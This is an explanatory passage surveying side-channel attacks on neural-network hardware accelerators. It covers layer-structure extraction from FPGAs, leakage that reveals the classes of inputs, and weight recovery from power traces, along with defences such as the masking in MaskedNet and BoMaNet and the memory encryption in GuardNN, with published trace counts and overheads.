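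Zhang, Yasaei and colleagues, in *Stealing Neural Network Structure through Remote FPGA Side-channel Analysis*, placed 20 of these oscillators beside a neural network on a ZedBoard, a small FPGA board. Power fell briefly between layers while the chip waited for the next layer's settings and weights, which showed where each layer began. Machine-learning models trained on other networks then identified the layer's type, size and other settings.

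The attack identified more than 90% of these details in all three networks tested, and 94.52% in VGG16, an image classifier. It recovered no weights, because the attacker could not choose the inputs. The researchers found no cloud provider that let customers share an FPGA in this way, so they could not test the attack on a real service.

*Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* tested how well power traces reveal an accelerator's number format and how many calculations it performs in parallel. The targets were eight versions of a small digit classifier built with FINN, which gives each layer its own circuit. The versions covered every combination of four levels of parallelism and two number formats, four-bit and six-bit. A sensor on the same FPGA recorded 800 traces from each version.

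| Classifier | Accuracy with one trace | Accuracy with four traces averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 91.84% | 96.78% |
| Random forest | 96.70% | 99.96% |

These figures average the accuracy for the two settings; random guessing would average 37.5%. Analysing a single trace took less than half a second. But the attacker knew that the accelerator came from FINN and which settings were possible, and had trained the classifiers on traces from all eight versions. A real design could also use different settings for every layer.

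Power use and radio emissions can also reveal what a user feeds into the network. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, held an electromagnetic probe near the back of a FINN device while it classified 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained a second network on 90% of the recordings to predict each image's class. It predicted the class correctly for 43.8% of the remaining recordings, compared with 10% for guessing.

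The leakage depended on how many arithmetic units the design used. A design with fewer units reuses each one more often, which takes longer.

| Reuse of arithmetic units | Class predicted correctly | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| High | 26.6% | 241 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |

Slowing the device by a factor of 13 halved the attack's accuracy but did not stop it. Changing the implementation worked better. When Liu and colleagues trained the attack on one version of the circuit and used it on another, accuracy fell to about 10–15%. That protects a user only if the attacker can't get a matching device to train on, and an attacker probably can if the product is mass-produced. The attack revealed nothing about the weights or any key.

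### Measuring the weights

In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu tried to extract the weights themselves, and then to protect them. Their target was a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, in which every weight was either +1 or −1. The chip added the weighted inputs in pairs, then added those results in pairs, and so on.

After two rounds of addition, a register holds the sum of four weighted inputs. The attacker knows the inputs, so there are only 16 possible combinations of weights to test. Identifying the right one with 99.99% confidence took about 45,000 traces, which the attacker can reuse for other weights. The attacker doesn't need to see the network's output, so returning only a label doesn't prevent this attack, although it makes query attacks much slower.

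### Masking a sum

Masking splits each secret-dependent value into random parts and calculates with the parts separately. Suppose a neuron has inputs 200 and 50 with weights +1 and −1, so its sum is 150. For each input, the chip generates a random number, called the mask, and subtracts it from the input to get the masked value.

| | Mask | Masked value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input, weight +1 | 90 | 110 | 200 |
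| Second input, weight −1 | 170 | −120 | 50 |
| First minus second | −80 | 230 | 150 |

The chip calculates −80 and 230 separately, with new masks for every image, so both numbers change even when the inputs and weights stay the same. The network needs only the sign of their sum, 150. The chip works out this sign bit by bit, using more random bits, and never stores the sum.

The signs of the masked values still reveal information. If masks range from 0 to 255, an input of 240 minus its mask is negative only about 6% of the time. A weight of −1 reverses the sign, so an attacker who knows the input is 240 and can detect the sign will soon learn the weight. Ciphers avoid this because their arithmetic wraps around, like a clock, and has no negative numbers. Dubey and colleagues handled the sign bit separately, using gates that also compute the opposite value to keep power use nearly constant.

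| Attack on *MaskedNet* | Result |
|---|---|
| Masks switched off | Succeeded after 200 traces |
| Masks on, one value at a time | Failed with 100,000 traces |
| Masks on, both parts combined | Succeeded after about 3,700 traces |
| Sign bit only | Distinguishable after 40,000 traces |

A first-order attack targets one value at a time, and a second-order attack combines two parts. *MaskedNet* is designed to stop only first-order attacks and uses the second-order attack to check the test equipment, but a thief could use either. Against a second-order attack on the activation function, masking raised the number of traces needed from 200 to about 3,700. At its clock speed, the chip performs 3,700 classifications in little more than a second. The test board had unusually little electrical noise, so an attack on an ordinary product would probably require many more traces.

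### Masking every gate

In *BoMaNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu removed the sign problem by masking individual bits. They split each bit into two random shares whose XOR gives the original, so a 1 becomes either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. The chip does every addition with XOR and AND gates. It can compute XOR on each share separately, but AND requires products that mix the shares, so the chip adds a fresh random bit to hide the intermediate results. If that bit arrives late, a wire can briefly carry an unmasked value, so extra registers make the signals arrive together.

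The researchers tested whether the power traces depended on the data in any way. With 2 million traces, they found no first-order leakage except at the start, when the chip loads the image, and they attribute that leakage to the pixels, not the weights. One million traces were too few to reveal second-order leakage in the complete design, but they found it within 500,000 traces when they ran 32 copies of a masked AND gate alone at a slower clock speed.

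| Design | LUTs, unmasked | LUTs, masked | Cycles per image, unmasked | Cycles per image, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* | 20,296 | 55,508 | 3,192 | 7,248 |
| *BoMaNet* | 1,833 | 9,833 | 2.85 million | 2.94 million |

Dubey and colleagues put the overhead of *BoMaNet* at 3.5% in time and 5.9 times in area. The 3.5% is relative to a slow baseline, since the unmasked design has a single adder and needs almost 900 times as many cycles as the unmasked *MaskedNet*. A masked addition takes 100 cycles, so the chip works on 101 neurons at once to avoid waiting. This accounts for about two-thirds of the additional LUTs.

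In a follow-up, *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) cut the addition time to 31 cycles. They also made the chip start each layer at a random neuron, so that the same calculation no longer happened at the same moment in every trace. With this change, a second-order attack using 3 million traces failed. Another masked adder halved the combined overhead in area and time but leaked after 270,000 traces.

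These trace counts matter more for a neural network than for a cipher. Dubey and colleagues point out that encryption systems can replace their keys before an attacker has collected enough measurements. A network's weights usually stay the same while the product is in use.

All three designs recognise handwritten digits with one-bit weights, which need no real multipliers. Masking an eight-bit accelerator would involve far more AND gates. Much of the research on attacks also uses simpler devices. Potluri and Koushanfar found that about 64% of published work on stealing models from hardware, including defences, concerned devices that calculate one step at a time, although most commercial accelerators calculate in parallel. Parallel calculations add noise to each measurement, so trace counts from simple devices may understate the work needed to attack a large accelerator.

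### Encrypting everything outside the chip

Weights in separate memory chips are easier to steal, because reading them requires no power analysis. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes an accelerator that encrypts all the weights, inputs and intermediate results that leave it. Each accelerator has its own private key. A remote user checks the matching certificate, sends an encrypted model and inputs, and gets back encrypted results. The computer that controls the accelerator never receives the unencrypted data, because no instruction can output it.

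Memory encryption is often slow because the hardware has to keep track of version numbers for the data. GuardNN encrypts data by combining it with a string of bits calculated from a key, the memory address and a version number, which has to change with every write. If the same string encrypted two values, an attacker could XOR the results to cancel the string and learn how the values differ. A general-purpose processor stores the version numbers in memory and has to fetch them, and Hua and colleagues put the slowdown from general-purpose protection at about 30%. A neural accelerator reads and writes in a fixed order, so GuardNN can calculate the version numbers from a few counters on the chip. This reduced the slowdown to less than 2% for inference, in a prototype and in simulations.

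The fixed order also keeps timing and memory addresses independent of the weights, unless the accelerator skips some calculations to save time. Timing and addresses still depend on the network's architecture, which Hua and colleagues treat as public.

GuardNN leaves the inside of the chip exposed to the attacks described above. Its threat model excludes power and electromagnetic measurements and assumes that nobody can observe the accelerator's internal state. The chip must also store another secret, its private key, and the user must trust the manufacturer, which installs that key.

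The design protects a model owner who rents hardware from someone else. If the owner instead sells a product containing the chip, the buyer provides the inputs and reads the results, so encrypted memory would not prevent distillation or query attacks. The buyer could also measure the chip for as long as they liked.
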